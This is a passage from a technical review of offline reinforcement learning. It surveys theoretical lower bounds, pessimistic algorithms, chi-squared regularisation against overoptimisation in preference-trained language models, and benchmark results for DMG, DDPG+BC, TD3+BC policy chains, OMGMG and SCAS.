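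With $d = 8$, the value therefore doubles at every level. The recorded rewards are zero until the last level, where they are 1 or −1 with almost equal probability. A policy that starts in the first special state has a value of 1 if the average of these last rewards is $2^{-H}$, and a value of 0 if the average is zero. With 20 levels, the learner has to distinguish an average of about one millionth from zero, which takes on the order of a trillion samples.

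The features of that special state are far from any in the data, at a distance of 1 when every feature vector has length 1. The same construction works at a distance of 0.1, where the value can grow by a factor of about 1.17 per level. The total growth is then a factor of 4.7 over 10 levels but about 5.5 million over 100. Staying close to the data at each step slows the exponential growth but does not stop it.

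Wang and colleagues describe two ways to avoid the limit. One is to have only a small shift between the data and the policy at every step. Their bound on the squared error contains the product of every step's shift factor. Over 100 steps, a factor of 1.01 per step gives a product of 2.7, while 1.1 gives almost 14,000.

The other option is to assume Bellman completeness, which requires that a Bellman update of any function the learner can represent gives another function it can represent. The one-state loop violates this because a correct update gives both actions the same value, while the learner can only predict $w$ for one and $cw$ for the other. A larger network does not necessarily help, because it must also be able to represent the update of every function it adds. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out that a richer class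 of functions can violate the condition more severely.

### Good coverage is not enough either

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that learning can be hard even when the data cover every reachable state. In their theorem, the concentrability coefficient is at most 16 for every policy, and the learner has only two candidate Q-functions, one of which is correct. Even so, the number of samples that any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

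The only real choice in their task comes at the start. The safe action earns a known reward of 3/8 per step from then on. The risky action leads to one of many intermediate states, and from there to a final state X, which pays 1 per step, or Y, which pays nothing. The dataset also includes intermediate states that no policy can reach, some of which lead to a third final state, Z. The learner has to distinguish two cases:

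| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of recorded intermediate transitions that lead to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share that lead to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Better first action | safe | risky |

The reward at Z differs between the two cases, but the data never include it, and the totals in the data are the same in both. The learner could tell the cases apart by seeing the same intermediate state repeatedly, but with enough states it rarely does. The two candidate Q-functions don't help it sort the states, because each assigns the same value to all of them. Foster and colleagues call the inclusion of irrelevant states "over-coverage".

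They also prove a version in which the data come from real policies, so every recorded state is reachable. The number of samples must then grow with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon. The exponential growth starts slowly. The coverage term is only 4 when the coefficient is 64, but about a million when it is 640.

These constructions require randomness in the system. In deterministic systems, an existing algorithm succeeds when the data satisfy concentrability and the function class contains the correct Q-function, so this barrier does not apply to a deterministic simulated robot when both conditions hold.

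### Correct values can leave the choice open

Covering every policy is unrealistic, so many theorems assume coverage of the best policy only. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) answered an open question by proving that this is not enough, even if the learner's functions include the optimal Q-function and are Bellman complete.

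One counterexample depends on the value of an unseen action. The agent first chooses between two routes, whose immediate rewards average 0.5 and $0.5+\Delta$. The better route ends in a state where the recorded action gives a reward of 1. On the other route, the recorded action gives no reward, while one of two unseen actions gives a reward of 1. The data do not show which one, and a wrong guess can result in a reward of −2.

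The optimal value at the end of both routes is 1, because an optimal policy would take the right unseen action. The data don't identify that action, so the learner should use only the recorded action and needs to find the better route. The routes pass through large groups of states with identical optimal values, so the learner can't use those values to tell where each route leads. It can either collect about $1/\Delta^2$ samples to detect the difference in immediate reward, or collect enough samples to encounter the same intermediate states in both parts of the data.

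With $\Delta = 0.01$, the first option takes on the order of 10,000 samples. Until then, choosing a route at random loses about 0.5 on average, fifty times the difference to be detected. Valuing a state by its best unseen action is therefore risky when the final policy can't identify that action.

### What pessimism guarantees

Pessimistic algorithms lower their value estimates where data are scarce. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain the benefit with a single decision. Suppose one action has a true average reward of 0.6 and appears 100 times in the data, while 100 other actions have a true average of zero and appear once each. If the reward noise has standard deviation 1, the highest estimate among the rare actions will be about 2.5 because of maximisation bias. Subtracting 3 divided by the square root of each action's count lowers that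 estimate to −0.5 and the good action's estimate to 0.3, so the learner chooses the good action.

For sequences of decisions, their algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ at each step $h$. If the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, the learned policy's loss relative to the optimal one is at most

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

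The expectation is taken under the optimal policy $\pi^*$, so having little data about bad actions does not increase the bound. Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound for tasks in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on their guarantee by more than a factor that depends mainly on the number of features and the horizon.

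In these linear tasks, the penalty depends on the coverage numbers $\mathscr{C}$ in the table of actions above. Ignoring a small regularisation term, the penalty for $n$ samples is $b\sqrt{\mathscr{C}/n}$, where $b$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose the actions 0.4 and 0.5 again earn 0.5 and 0.6 on average, and $b$ is 1. With 100 samples, the learner chooses an action of about 0.48, between the recorded ones, but with 1,000 it chooses 1.0, the end of the permitted range.

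This form of pessimism protects against noise but not against a wrong model, because the learner treats the linear model as certain. More data therefore make it more willing to extrapolate. If the reward actually peaked at 0.6, the learner could not discover this from more samples at 0.4 and 0.5.

Xie and colleagues make weaker assumptions. For each policy, their method collects all candidate value functions that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation on the data and takes the lowest value any of them gives the starting state. It then selects the policy with the highest such value. Subtracting a separate penalty at every state-action pair can make the total far too pessimistic, and this method avoids doing so.

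The resulting policy's loss, compared with any other policy, can be split into two parts. The first comes from regions the data cover and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The second comes from regions outside the data and disappears if all the remaining candidate functions agree there. In that case, an unseen action is harmless because the data and the model together determine its value.

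The method also guarantees that the policy is at most slightly worse than the behaviour policy, by an amount that shrinks as the dataset grows. These guarantees require a function class that can represent the values of every policy considered and is complete for each one. The counterexample of Liu and colleagues assumes these properties only for the optimal Q-function. Searching through all policies is also impractical. The guarantee for a practical version tightens much more slowly, so halving the bound takes 32 times as much data instead of four times.

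Liu and colleagues show that pessimism about values can differ from pessimism about policies. Suppose two descriptions of a task fit the data:

| Action | Reward in world A | Reward in world B |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 0.49 |
| $y$ | 0 | 0.51 |

A learner that compares the worst outcome of each action chooses $x$, which earns at least 0.49. A learner that first assumes the world with the lower optimal value, here B, chooses $y$. In world A, $y$ earns 1 less than the best action, while in world B, $x$ earns only 0.02 less than the best action.

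They also identify extra conditions that make learning possible. For continuous actions, one condition is that the optimal action beats every other by at least

$$\kappa \times (\text{distance in features})^{p}$$

for some $\kappa > 0$ and $p \ge 1$. The opening example needed an upper limit on curvature so that a short step would be safe, while this condition with $p = 2$ needs a peak that is sharp enough for the learner to find. A reward such as $1-(a-0.6)^2$ can satisfy both. With a value of $p = 2$, balancing the terms in their bound gives a loss that falls with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

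### The price of a wider choice

An algorithm designer still has to decide how many policies the learner may consider. Kumar and colleagues derive a bound that contains both the benefit and the cost of allowing more. If the training targets may use any policy in a set $\Pi$, the eventual loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\right]$$

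Here $\bar\delta$ is the average Bellman error at the actions these policies choose. $C(\Pi)$ measures how far the policies can move from the data, and $\alpha(\Pi)$ measures how much the restriction to $\Pi$ lowers the best target. A wider set increases the first and reduces the second. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\bar\delta = 0.001$, for example:

| Set of policies | $C(\Pi)$ | $\alpha(\Pi)$ | Bound on the loss |
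|---|---|---|---|
| narrow | 1 | 0.5 | 59.9 |
| wider | 3 | 0.1 | 39.7 |
| very wide | 10 | 0 | 99 |

The intermediate set has the best guarantee. In practice, a wider set would probably raise $\bar\delta$ as well.

Kumar and colleagues suggest allowing only actions that the behaviour policy takes with probability at least $\varepsilon$, and bound $C(\Pi)$ for the policies this allows. The bound shows the direction of the trade-off but is too loose for choosing $\varepsilon$. For example, the limit on $C(\Pi)$ is about 89,000 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the data come from a single policy, and the rarest state that the allowed policies can reach makes up 0.1% of the data. The rule also depends on how often an action occurs, not on its distance from other actions, so it gives no guarantee for actions just outside the behaviour policy's range.

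### Language models and fixed preference data

Coverage matters in the same way when developers train a language model on a fixed set of human preferences between answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model to favour the preferred answers, with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty to discourage it from moving far from a reference model. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation, where the model exploits errors in what it has learned about people's preferences.

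The weakness comes from the logarithm. Let $\pi$ be the new model's probability for an answer and $\pi_0$ the reference model's. The KL penalty averages $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new model's answers, while the chi-squared penalty averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right], \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right] - 1$$

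Suppose the reference model gives an answer with probability one in a million, and the new model raises that to 10%. The KL penalty is only about 1.06, while the chi-squared penalty is about 10,000. The ratio $\pi/\pi_0$ is a coverage ratio, with the reference model in place of the data distribution, so the chi-squared term directly penalizes the model for relying on poorly covered answers.

Suppose next that the learned reward is 14 too high for this answer and equal for all others. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the optimal policy gives this answer 55% of the time. With a chi-squared penalty of the same strength, the answer's probability rises only to about eight in a million.

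Huang and colleagues add the chi-squared penalty to DPO by changing one line of the algorithm. They prove a guarantee that requires the data to cover only one good policy (single-policy coverage), not every policy the model might adopt. But the penalty depends on an answer's probability, not on its similarity to other answers, so a good answer that the reference model almost never gives receives the same penalty whether it differs from a common answer by one word or completely.

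## When has mild extrapolation helped in experiments, and when has it hurt?

Researchers cannot predict from theory whether going beyond the recorded actions will help on a particular dataset, so they test it in simulators. The results vary greatly with the kind of data.

### DMG's gains by type of data

In 2024, Mao and colleagues tested DMG on fifteen D4RL locomotion datasets and the six AntMaze datasets, with five training runs on each. DMG's scores totaled 1182.8 on locomotion, compared with 1033.1 for implicit Q-learning (IQL), and 439.4 on AntMaze, compared with 392.4 for IQL. DMG had the highest score of ten methods on 18 of the 21 datasets.

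Adding up the scores of the three simulated robots shows where the locomotion gain arose:

| Locomotion data | IQL, sum over three robots | DMG, sum over three robots | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 26.4 | 54.0 | 27.6 |
| medium | 191.9 | 247.9 | 56.0 |
| medium-replay | 212.7 | 243.0 | 30.3 |
| medium-expert | 287.8 | 315.9 | 28.1 |
| expert | 314.3 | 322.1 | 7.8 |

The Hopper medium dataset alone accounts for almost a quarter of the total, with IQL scoring 66.2 and DMG 100.6. In such data, better torques probably lie close to the recorded ones, and an actor that follows the Q-function a short way can find them. But IQL is a weak baseline on this dataset. The one-step method scored 87.5 in the same comparison, so DMG leads it by 13.1 points, compared with 34.4 over IQL.

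On random data, DMG more than doubled IQL's scores for HalfCheetah (from 13.1 to 28.8) and Hopper (from 7.9 to 20.4), although the Hopper runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.4. On Walker2d, DMG scored 4.8, slightly less than IQL's 5.4. A two-legged robot that moves at random soon falls over, so the data may contain too few useful postures to learn from.

Mao and colleagues also added DMG to two other in-sample methods, SQL and XQL, on nine datasets. SQL's total score rose from 747.5 to 804.2 and XQL's from 725.3 to 792.7. SQL did not improve on the three medium-expert datasets, where its scores fell from 94.0 to 93.5 on HalfCheetah, from 111.8 to 110.4 on Hopper and from 110.0 to 109.6 on Walker2d. These drops are small enough to be noise.

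One of DMG's larger gains over IQL was on Hopper's medium-expert data, where it raised the score from 91.5 to 110.4, but SQL reached 111.8 there without DMG. SQL learns its values from recorded actions alone, so a method of that kind could find a good policy even though IQL did not. This result doesn't support Mao and colleagues' conclusion that in-sample methods perform worse largely because they avoid generalisation, although the results on the medium data do.

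Other methods that use nearby actions can do about as well as DMG. SQOG, by Yao and colleagues, averaged 70.7 on twelve locomotion datasets, while DMG averaged 71.7 on twelve, excluding the pure expert ones. TD3+BC averages 58.2 on both sets, so the datasets appear to be the same. The similar scores give no reason to think that DMG's blended target is essential for locomotion.

On AntMaze, more than half of DMG's gain over IQL came from the two large mazes, where scores rose from 42.0 to 55.4 and from 46.0 to 58.8. TD3+BC, which gives full weight to the values of its actor's actions in the targets, scored 0 on both. This contrast fits the idea that errors build up over long routes, but it does not prove it, because TD3+BC also lacks the expectile network that DMG takes from IQL.

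When Mao and colleagues repeated the tests with ten runs per dataset, DMG scored a total of 1187.2 on locomotion and 435.9 on AntMaze, so a lucky choice of five random seeds does not explain the results. On Walker2d's random data, it averaged 7.7, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3.0, so it is hard to distinguish from IQL there.

Training can use more extrapolation once the robot can try actions out. Mao and colleagues continued the AntMaze training for a million steps in the simulator and raised $\lambda$, the weight of unseen actions in the targets, from 0.25 to 0.5. They also cut $\nu$, the penalty that holds the actor near good recorded actions, from 0.5 to 0.005. DMG's total score rose to 556.4 and IQL's to 490.4. They raised $\lambda$ no further because errors at unseen actions remain large in these mazes even with new data.

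### A different penalty for expert data

All the offline results use $\lambda = 0.25$, but the penalty weight $\nu$ varies with the data. Mao and colleagues set it to 0.1 for random, medium and medium-replay data, 0.5 for AntMaze, and 10 for expert and medium-expert data.

In the earlier torque example, $\nu = 0.1$ moved the actor from the recorded 0.5 to 0.517, while $\nu = 10$ would move it only to 0.5002. DMG's good scores on expert data therefore come from a policy constrained to stay much closer to the data, and they do not show that the extrapolation that helped on medium data would also be safe on expert data.

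Mao and colleagues also varied each setting on its own. With $\nu$ fixed at 0.1, raising $\lambda$ increased the learned values, which diverged in several runs when $\lambda$ was high. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.25, lowering $\nu$ also increased the learned values. In both cases, a moderate setting performed best.

The first of these tests penalized the actor only weakly. It shows that giving unseen actions a large weight is dangerous when the policy can move fairly freely, but it doesn't show what happens under a stronger penalty. TD3+BC gives these actions full weight, and its scores on expert data (96.7, 107.8 and 110.2) are close to DMG's (95.9, 111.5 and 114.7). This weight and the strength of the penalty partly substitute for each other, so the best value of one depends on the other.

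### How much comes from the policy alone?

The totals above don't separate the effect of DMG's blended targets from the effect of its actor, which follows the Q-function instead of only imitating recorded actions. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested the actor's effect separately. They trained Q-functions with methods whose targets never depend on the final policy, then derived policies from the same Q-functions in three ways.

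The first was IQL's weighted imitation. The sampling method draws several actions from a model that imitates the data and takes the one with the highest learned value. DDPG+BC trains an actor to increase the learned value, with an imitation term to hold it near the data. Park and colleagues ran 15,488 training runs on eight tasks, with varying amounts of data for the Q-function and for the policy. The table gives some of the average scores, whose scales differ between tasks:

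| Task and value learning | Weighted imitation | Sampling | DDPG+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data, IQL | 99 | 140 | 191 |
| Walker, exploratory data, one-step | 94 | 125 | 193 |
| Kitchen robot, IQL | 80 | 75 | 86 |
| Hopper, D4RL data, IQL | 53 | 43 | 52 |
| Large AntMaze, IQL | 12 | 24 | 17 |
| Large AntMaze, one-step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot arm with camera images, IQL | 23 | 14 | 20 |

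DDPG+BC did about as well as weighted imitation or better in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value learning, the exception being the robot arm with IQL values. On the exploratory Walker data, switching from IQL to one-step values changed the score of weighted imitation by 5 points, while switching from weighted imitation to DDPG+BC raised the score by 92. In the large AntMaze, value learning mattered more than how the policy was chosen, and one-step values did poorly with every way of choosing it.

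The exploratory data came from policies meant to produce varied behavior, so they cover many actions but contain few good sequences. DDPG+BC helped most on these data. Park and colleagues point out that weighted imitation can only produce actions inside the convex hull of the recorded ones, while DDPG+BC can go outside it. In their plot of Walker actions, those from weighted imitation clustered near zero, while those from DDPG+BC spread much wider.

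The gain may have causes other than extrapolation. The exponential weights in weighted imitation can be so uneven that the policy effectively learns from a small part of the data and overfits. For example, an action with weight $e^{10}$ counts almost 3,000 times as much as one with weight $e^2$. The weights also lose their effect if the network memorises each state's single recorded action.

The sampling method gives a rough idea of how much these problems matter, because it uses the Q-function to choose among actions that resemble the data. On Walker with IQL values it scored 140, which is 41 points above weighted imitation and 51 below DDPG+BC. Choosing better among such actions could therefore account for nearly half of the 92-point gap between those two methods. In the large AntMaze with IQL values, sampling scored 24, while DDPG+BC, which follows the slope of the Q-function, scored 17.

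Wider coverage also helped when it lowered the quality of the data. Park and colleagues collected data for an ant maze and a simulated hand that manipulates a pen, using expert policies with different amounts of random noise added to their actions. Performance generally improved with noisier data, which they attribute mainly to better coverage of states. With little data in the maze, weighted imitation made poor use of the Q-function, while DDPG+BC kept improving as the Q-function got better.

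A trained policy can also extrapolate at the moment of decision. Park and colleagues took the action that the policy proposed and moved it a little way up the slope of the learned value:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how far the action moves. If the policy proposes a torque of 0.50, the learned value rises by 2 per unit of torque and $\beta$ is 0.01, the robot applies $0.50 + 0.01 \times 2 = 0.52$. Training stays the same, so a wrong slope affects only the choice of action. This change takes one line of code, and it improved on ordinary IQL in many of the eight tasks tested.

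Park and colleagues advise against using weighted imitation at all and recommend DDPG+BC with any value-learning method. Later results are a reason for more caution. Choi and colleagues (2026) combined IQL values with an actor similar to DDPG+BC and tested it on expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah. At one setting, this actor failed even with a single improvement step, while weighted imitation kept a high return. The two methods' settings are not comparable, and a stronger imitation term might have prevented the failure. Park and colleagues tuned the strength of that term separately for each case, so their scores show what DDPG+BC can achieve with a good setting.

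### One large step or four small ones

Choi and colleagues used their chains of policies to test whether a policy can safely move further from the data in several small steps than in one large one. The imitation term ties the first policy to the recorded actions and each later policy to the one before it. Only the last policy controls the robot.

A chain of $K$ policies divides a nominal budget $T$ into steps of size $T/K$. With one policy, the method is TD3+BC, and $T$ is half of the constant that Fujimoto and Gu usually set to 2.5, or 1.25. The budget sets the weight of the learned value relative to staying close, so it does not measure an actual distance.

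Several small steps can lead somewhere that no single step can. Suppose an action has two dimensions, its learned value is $-\tfrac12(x_1^2 + 2x_2^2)$, and the starting action is $(1,1)$. Each step of size $h$ maximises the value minus the squared distance moved divided by $2h$. One step then leads to

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+h},\ \frac{1}{1+2h}\right)$$

Two steps of size 1 lead to $(1/4,\,1/9)$. A single step needs $h = 3$ to reach $1/4$ in the first dimension, and the second dimension is then $1/7$. The two steps therefore end closer to the optimum at zero in the second dimension, where the value is steeper. Whether this helps depends on whether the learned value is right.

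The main experiment covered nine tasks, pairing each of the three locomotion robots with medium, medium-replay and expert data. It used four training runs for each task at each of eighteen budgets from 0.05 to 40. The table gives the average scores. Its last column covers only budgets above 1.5 and gives the share of task and budget combinations with an average score below 20.

| Policy | Budget up to 1.5 | Above 1.5, up to 10 | Above 10, up to 40 | Scores below 20 |
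|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC (one step) | 66.6 | 41.9 | 19.3 | 53.7% |
| two steps | 69.0 | 63.8 | 24.9 | 41.7% |
| three steps | 68.7 | 71.2 | 33.2 | 35.2% |
| four steps | 69.1 | 79.9 | 41.4 | 25.0% |

At small budgets, the number of steps hardly matters. As the budget grows, TD3+BC soon gets worse, while the four-step chain improves at first but also does badly above a budget of 10. Much of the four-step chain's advantage over shorter chains comes from avoiding collapse. It beat the three-step chain by 8.3 points over the two higher budget ranges, and 65% of that gain came from cases where the three-step chain scored below 20 and the four-step chain scored at least 20.

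Choi and colleagues chose the boundaries of the three ranges after seeing the results, and the middle range begins just above TD3+BC's best budget. The chain's 38-point lead in that range is therefore over TD3+BC with a badly chosen budget. In a fairer test, they chose each method's best budget on two robots and applied it to the third. The four-step chain averaged 78.4 and TD3+BC 74.8. The chain was 17.1 points better on Hopper and 2.8 on Walker2d, but 8.9 worse on HalfCheetah.

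### Cautious targets and a bolder policy

In these chains, only the first policy affects the Q-function, by supplying the actions for the training targets. The first policy of a four-step chain is therefore TD3+BC with a quarter of the budget. This design can keep extrapolation small in the targets while the policy that controls the robot extrapolates further.

Measurements at five budgets, with two training runs each, confirmed the separation. The first policy stayed closer to the recorded next actions than TD3+BC did with the same total budget, and the last policy was further from them than the first by a median factor of 1.365. Choi and colleagues also used TD3+BC's Q-function to measure, for both methods, how much the target values change when the first policy's actions replace the recorded ones. The median change was 38% smaller for the four-step chain. None of these measurements shows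 that the chain's Q-function was more accurate.

The first policy also accounts for most of the improvement at intermediate budgets. It averaged 70.4, compared with 41.9 for TD3+BC at the full budget and 79.6 for the last policy in the same evaluation. About three quarters of the chain's advantage therefore comes from training the first policy and the Q-function with a smaller step, which anyone could do by lowering TD3+BC's constant. The later policies add 9.1 points, with a 95% interval from −5.4 to 23.6. At budgets from 12 to 20, they add nothing on average.

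Later steps can still help when the first is very small. With steps of size 0.1, two steps averaged 67.9 and one step averaged 62.6. Taking two steps also doubles the total budget, so the comparison shows that a very cautious policy could improve by moving further, but not that it needed multiple steps to do so.

Another control tested re-centring, Choi and colleagues' term for tying each policy in the four-step chain to its immediate predecessor. It compared this with a version in which the later policies all stayed tied to the first, using the same step size and amount of actor training for both.

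Re-centring changed the average score by −0.73, with a 95% interval from −10.6 to 8.1. The effect ranged from a gain of 24.9 on Hopper's medium data to a loss of 32.8 on HalfCheetah's expert data. In two HalfCheetah runs at larger budgets, returns were already low at the second policy. The version tied to the first policy then recovered, while re-centring lowered the return further. If the learned slope is wrong, each re-centring moves the starting point further in the wrong direction.

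Extra steps help under more than one way of computing them. In one variant, each policy imitates the previous policy's action after a small shift in the direction that increases the learned value. At budgets from 4 to 20, going from two steps to three raised this variant's average from 38.4 to 46.4 and the standard version's from 41.2 to 51.9. TD3+BC averaged 25.4. With IQL values and a DDPG+BC-like actor, longer chains also did better at intermediate budgets, but every chain lost the gain at the largest budget, so more steps delay the failure without preventing it.

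### Several agents acting together

When several agents act at once, their joint action can be new even though each agent's part of it is familiar. Suppose two robots carry a table around a post, and the dataset shows both steering left (−0.8) or both steering right (0.8). If one steers left and the other right, each repeats a recorded command, but the combination is 1.6 away from either recorded pair, and the robots drop the table. Ten recorded commands for each of five agents make 100,000 combinations, and most datasets would contain few of them for any one state.

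Duan, Zhou and colleagues, in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Global Moderate Generalization*, which appeared at a conference in May 2026, extended DMG to this setting. Their algorithm, OMGMG, limits the distance between joint actions in theory and blends the targets as DMG does. To keep learning manageable, it builds the joint value from a separate value for each agent:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(o,a) = \sum_i w_i(o)\,Q_i(o_i,a_i) + b(o)$$

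Here $o$ is the agents' joint observation, $o_i$ and $a_i$ are agent $i$'s own observation and action, and the weights $w_i$ cannot be negative. For a given observation, the joint value is a sum of separate contributions, which can mislead when success depends on coordination. If both recorded ways around the post have a value of 1, the learned values of the two mixed choices must also average 1, even if their true value is 0. The imitation term also applies to each agent separately, so it cannot rule out a bad combination of familiar actions.

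OMGMG nevertheless did well in the benchmarks. In the first group of tasks, several agents each control some of the joints of one simulated robot. The table compares average returns over five training runs with the best of five earlier methods:

| Task and data | Best earlier method | OMGMG |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 2,855 | 4,423 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 4,083 | 4,707 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,189 | 2,055 |
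| Hopper, expert | 2,828 | 2,684 |
| Ant, medium | 1,425 | 1,428 |
| Ant, medium-expert | 1,814 | 1,801 |

Some of the largest gains again came from medium and medium-replay data. On Hopper's expert data, OMGMG scored lower than ComaDICE, a method that stays within the recorded actions, and its runs varied far more, with a standard deviation of 470 compared with 63. On Ant, the recorded trajectories averaged 1,419 in the medium data and 2,055 in the expert data. Duan and colleagues regard these averages as a practical upper limit, which would explain why OMGMG and ComaDICE score almost the same on Ant.

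The second group of tasks is StarCraft II battles between teams of five units. OMGMG had the highest win rate on 11 of 12 datasets. On expert data for the Protoss team, it won 49.4% of battles, compared with 37.5% for the next best method. The exception was random data for the Terran team, where ComaDICE won 13.8% and OMGMG won 12.5%.

These battles use discrete actions, such as attacking a certain enemy or moving in a certain direction. One action cannot be changed gradually into another, so the continuity argument for trusting nearby values does not apply. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that discrete actions make it difficult to control how far the policy generalises. The wins show that the algorithm can work in such a task, but smoothness between neighbouring actions cannot be the reason.

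Their tests of $\lambda$ and $\nu$ gave results similar to DMG's. Raising $\lambda$ increased the learned values and made some settings diverge, while too small a $\nu$ inflated the values and made them erratic. The learned values were more sensitive to $\lambda$ than to $\nu$.

### Results by condition

In the table below, "targets" means values of unseen actions entered the training targets, and "policy only" means these values affected only the choice of action.

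| Data quality | Coverage | Task | Degree of extrapolation | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mediocre | one steady gait | Hopper, medium | small; targets at weight 0.25 | 66.2 with IQL, 100.6 with DMG | Mao and colleagues |
| half expert | good actions included | medium-expert, three robots | DMG added to SQL | no gain; changes of −0.4 to −1.4 | Mao and colleagues |
| random | many torques, perhaps few useful postures | Walker2d, random | small; targets at weight 0.25 | no clear difference from IQL | Mao and colleagues |
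| pieces of routes | no complete route needed | large AntMaze | small; targets at weight 0.25 | gains of 13.4 and 12.8 over IQL | Mao and colleagues |
| poor, exploratory | broad | Walker | policy only | 99 with weighted imitation, 191 with DDPG+BC | Park and colleagues |
| expert | narrow | Hopper and HalfCheetah | policy only, one setting | failure where weighted imitation did well | Choi and colleagues |
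| medium to expert | varied | nine locomotion tasks | one step, budget above 10; targets at full weight | average of 19.3, compared with 66.6 at budgets up to 1.5 | Choi and colleagues |
| medium to expert | varied | nine locomotion tasks | four steps, budget above 1.5 and up to 10; only the first step affects targets | average of 79.9, compared with 41.9 for one step | Choi and colleagues |
| mixed | many stages of training | HalfCheetah, several agents | blended targets, joint actions | return of 4,423, compared with 2,855 | Duan and colleagues |
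| mediocre, near the practical limit | one steady gait | Ant, several agents | blended targets, joint actions | almost none: 1,428, compared with 1,425 | Duan and colleagues |

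## Does the advice carry over to unseen states and tasks?

Mild extrapolation limits each action separately, but not how far a long series of actions can take the policy from the recorded states.

### How small deviations add up

Suppose a cart moves on a plane, and its next position is its current position plus its action. In every recorded run it drives straight ahead, so the sideways part of the action is 0. The policy may deviate from the recorded actions by up to 0.05, and it always steers 0.05 to the left because the learned values wrongly rise in that direction. Every action stays within the limit, but after 100 steps the cart is 5 units to the left of anything in the data.

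How fast a deviation grows depends on the system. If each step multiplies the existing deviation by $L$ and a new action adds up to $\epsilon$, the deviation after $T$ steps can reach

$$\epsilon\,\frac{L^T-1}{L-1}$$

or $\epsilon T$ if $L = 1$. For $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 100 steps:

| Factor $L$ | Example | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | a system that settles back by itself | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | the cart | 5 |
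| 1.1 | a body that is tipping over | about 6,900 |

A real robot would fall long before reaching the last figure. Errors in random directions partly cancel, and for the cart they would typically add up to about 0.5, but a policy that follows a wrong slope in the Q-function errs in the same direction at every step.

Unseen actions are only one cause of unseen states. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) also list chance, which can produce an unfamiliar starting position or outcome, and disturbances such as wind or a person bumping into the robot. A policy that used only recorded actions would therefore still meet unseen states, where training has not constrained the action its network outputs. Park and colleagues also attribute many of offline learning's weak results to policies generalising poorly in such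 states.

### Steering back towards the data

The algorithm of Mao and colleagues, SCAS, trains the policy to recover. It first fits a dynamics model $M$, a network that predicts the next state from a state and an action. Then it takes a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$, shifts $s$ by a little random noise to get an artificial state $\hat s$, and penalises the policy if its action at $\hat s$ would not lead to $s'$:

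$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat s}\left[e^{\beta(V(s')-V(s))}\,\|M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))-s'\|^2\right]$$

Suppose the noise shifts the cart's sideways position from 0 to 0.1. The penalty is then smallest if the policy steers by −0.1. A policy that learned this rule but still erred by 0.05 at every step would stay 0.05 off course instead of drifting 5 units away.

The exponential gives more weight to transitions that lead to better states. With $\beta = 1$, a transition that raises the value by 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one that leaves it unchanged. With $\beta = 0$, the policy learns to return to any recorded state, including a bad one. Mao and colleagues found that a fairly large $\beta$ was crucial, though 10 was too large.

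Recovery can require an unusual action. If a gust pushes the cart 0.3 units sideways, a policy that must stay within 0.05 of the recorded action needs six steps to get back, while an unrestricted one needs one. SCAS measures distance by where an action leads, so it permits the larger correction. This also removes the problem of units, because a motor's command can change freely if it hardly affects the next state. But SCAS relies on the dynamics model's predictions at artificial states, where the model has to extrapolate. Near a contact, where a slightly weaker torque makes the robot catch its toe, a smooth model could make the same mistake as a smooth Q-function.

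At recorded states, the same penalty discourages unseen actions. Mao and colleagues prove, for tasks small enough to represent in a table, that policies minimising an idealised version of the penalty use only actions from the behaviour policy. The full objective also rewards high learned values, so the proof does not cover the complete algorithm. In their tests, however, learned values diverged early without the penalty and stayed close to the policy's actual returns with it.

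SCAS scored 810.1 across twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 718.8 for implicit Q-learning (IQL), and 410.8 on AntMaze, compared with 392.4 for IQL. Hopper accounts for about 85 of the 91 points gained on locomotion. Although Hopper falls easily, learning to recover may not explain its gain, because Walker2d can fall too and gained only about 3 points. DMG, which has no recovery mechanism, scored higher on both groups of tasks (about 861 and 439.4), but its settings varied with the data, while SCAS used one setting throughout.

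The tests with disturbances are better evidence for recovery. Mao and colleagues trained policies on the ordinary data, then added random noise of magnitude 0.5 to the actions at some steps of the test episodes. SCAS did better than TD3+BC, conservative Q-learning (CQL) and an earlier correction method at every level of disturbance, and its scores fell less.

### When a learned model supplies the states

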